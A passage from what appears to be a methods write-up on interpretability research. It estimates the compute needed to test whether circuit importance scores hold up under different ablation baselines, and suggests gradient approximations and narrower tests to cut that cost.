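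Researchers can compute confidence intervals by bootstrapping the reference set, as long as they resample whole prompts or pages instead of single tokens. The test prompts need a separate interval, because comparing the two shows whether a study would gain more from adding reference texts or test prompts.

### What the test would cost

For a finished circuit, the test takes little compute. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so each replacement takes one run over the test prompts. Using 20 resampled reference sets for each of the two means, plus one run with zeros, requires 41 runs, or 8,200 prompts in total for a test set of 200.

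Ranking every component separately takes much more compute. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks. For the model with 1,188, the same 41 runs per component would require processing about 9.7 million prompts. Running only the three replacements, without resampling, would require about 713,000. The models also have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so ablating neurons one by one would be impractical for most groups.

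Gradients offer a cheaper first pass. The approximation of importance from the earlier comparison of means can be rearranged as

$$I_D \approx \mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}[a(x)\cdot g(x)] - \mu_D\cdot\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}[g(x)]$$

Neither expectation depends on the reference distribution, so the researcher can compute both in one pass over the task prompts and then try any number of pooled means. Each mean requires only a multiplication and a subtraction per component. Position-wise means need the same two expectations at each position. Resampling the reference set also takes almost no compute if the researcher has stored the average activation for each reference prompt.

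This kind of approximation is often poor, as Mueller and colleagues note, and it is least reliable when the mean is far from the task activations. Researchers should therefore use it only to choose which components to ablate properly. Good candidates are components that change rank between corpora, are near the cut-off for the top group, or have a large mean shift even if their estimated rank stays the same. Also ablating a few randomly chosen components would show how often the approximation misses a change.

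Optimal ablation would be a useful fourth replacement because it shows how much of a component's score would appear whichever constant was used. Mueller and colleagues found it too slow to run on larger models, so it may be practical only for small models or a short list of components.

Researchers with little computing time could run the test on their main claim alone. If their conclusion depends on three heads, they can ablate those heads with each replacement, do the same for a few heads they consider unimportant, and publish the scores for comparison even if the ranking changes.
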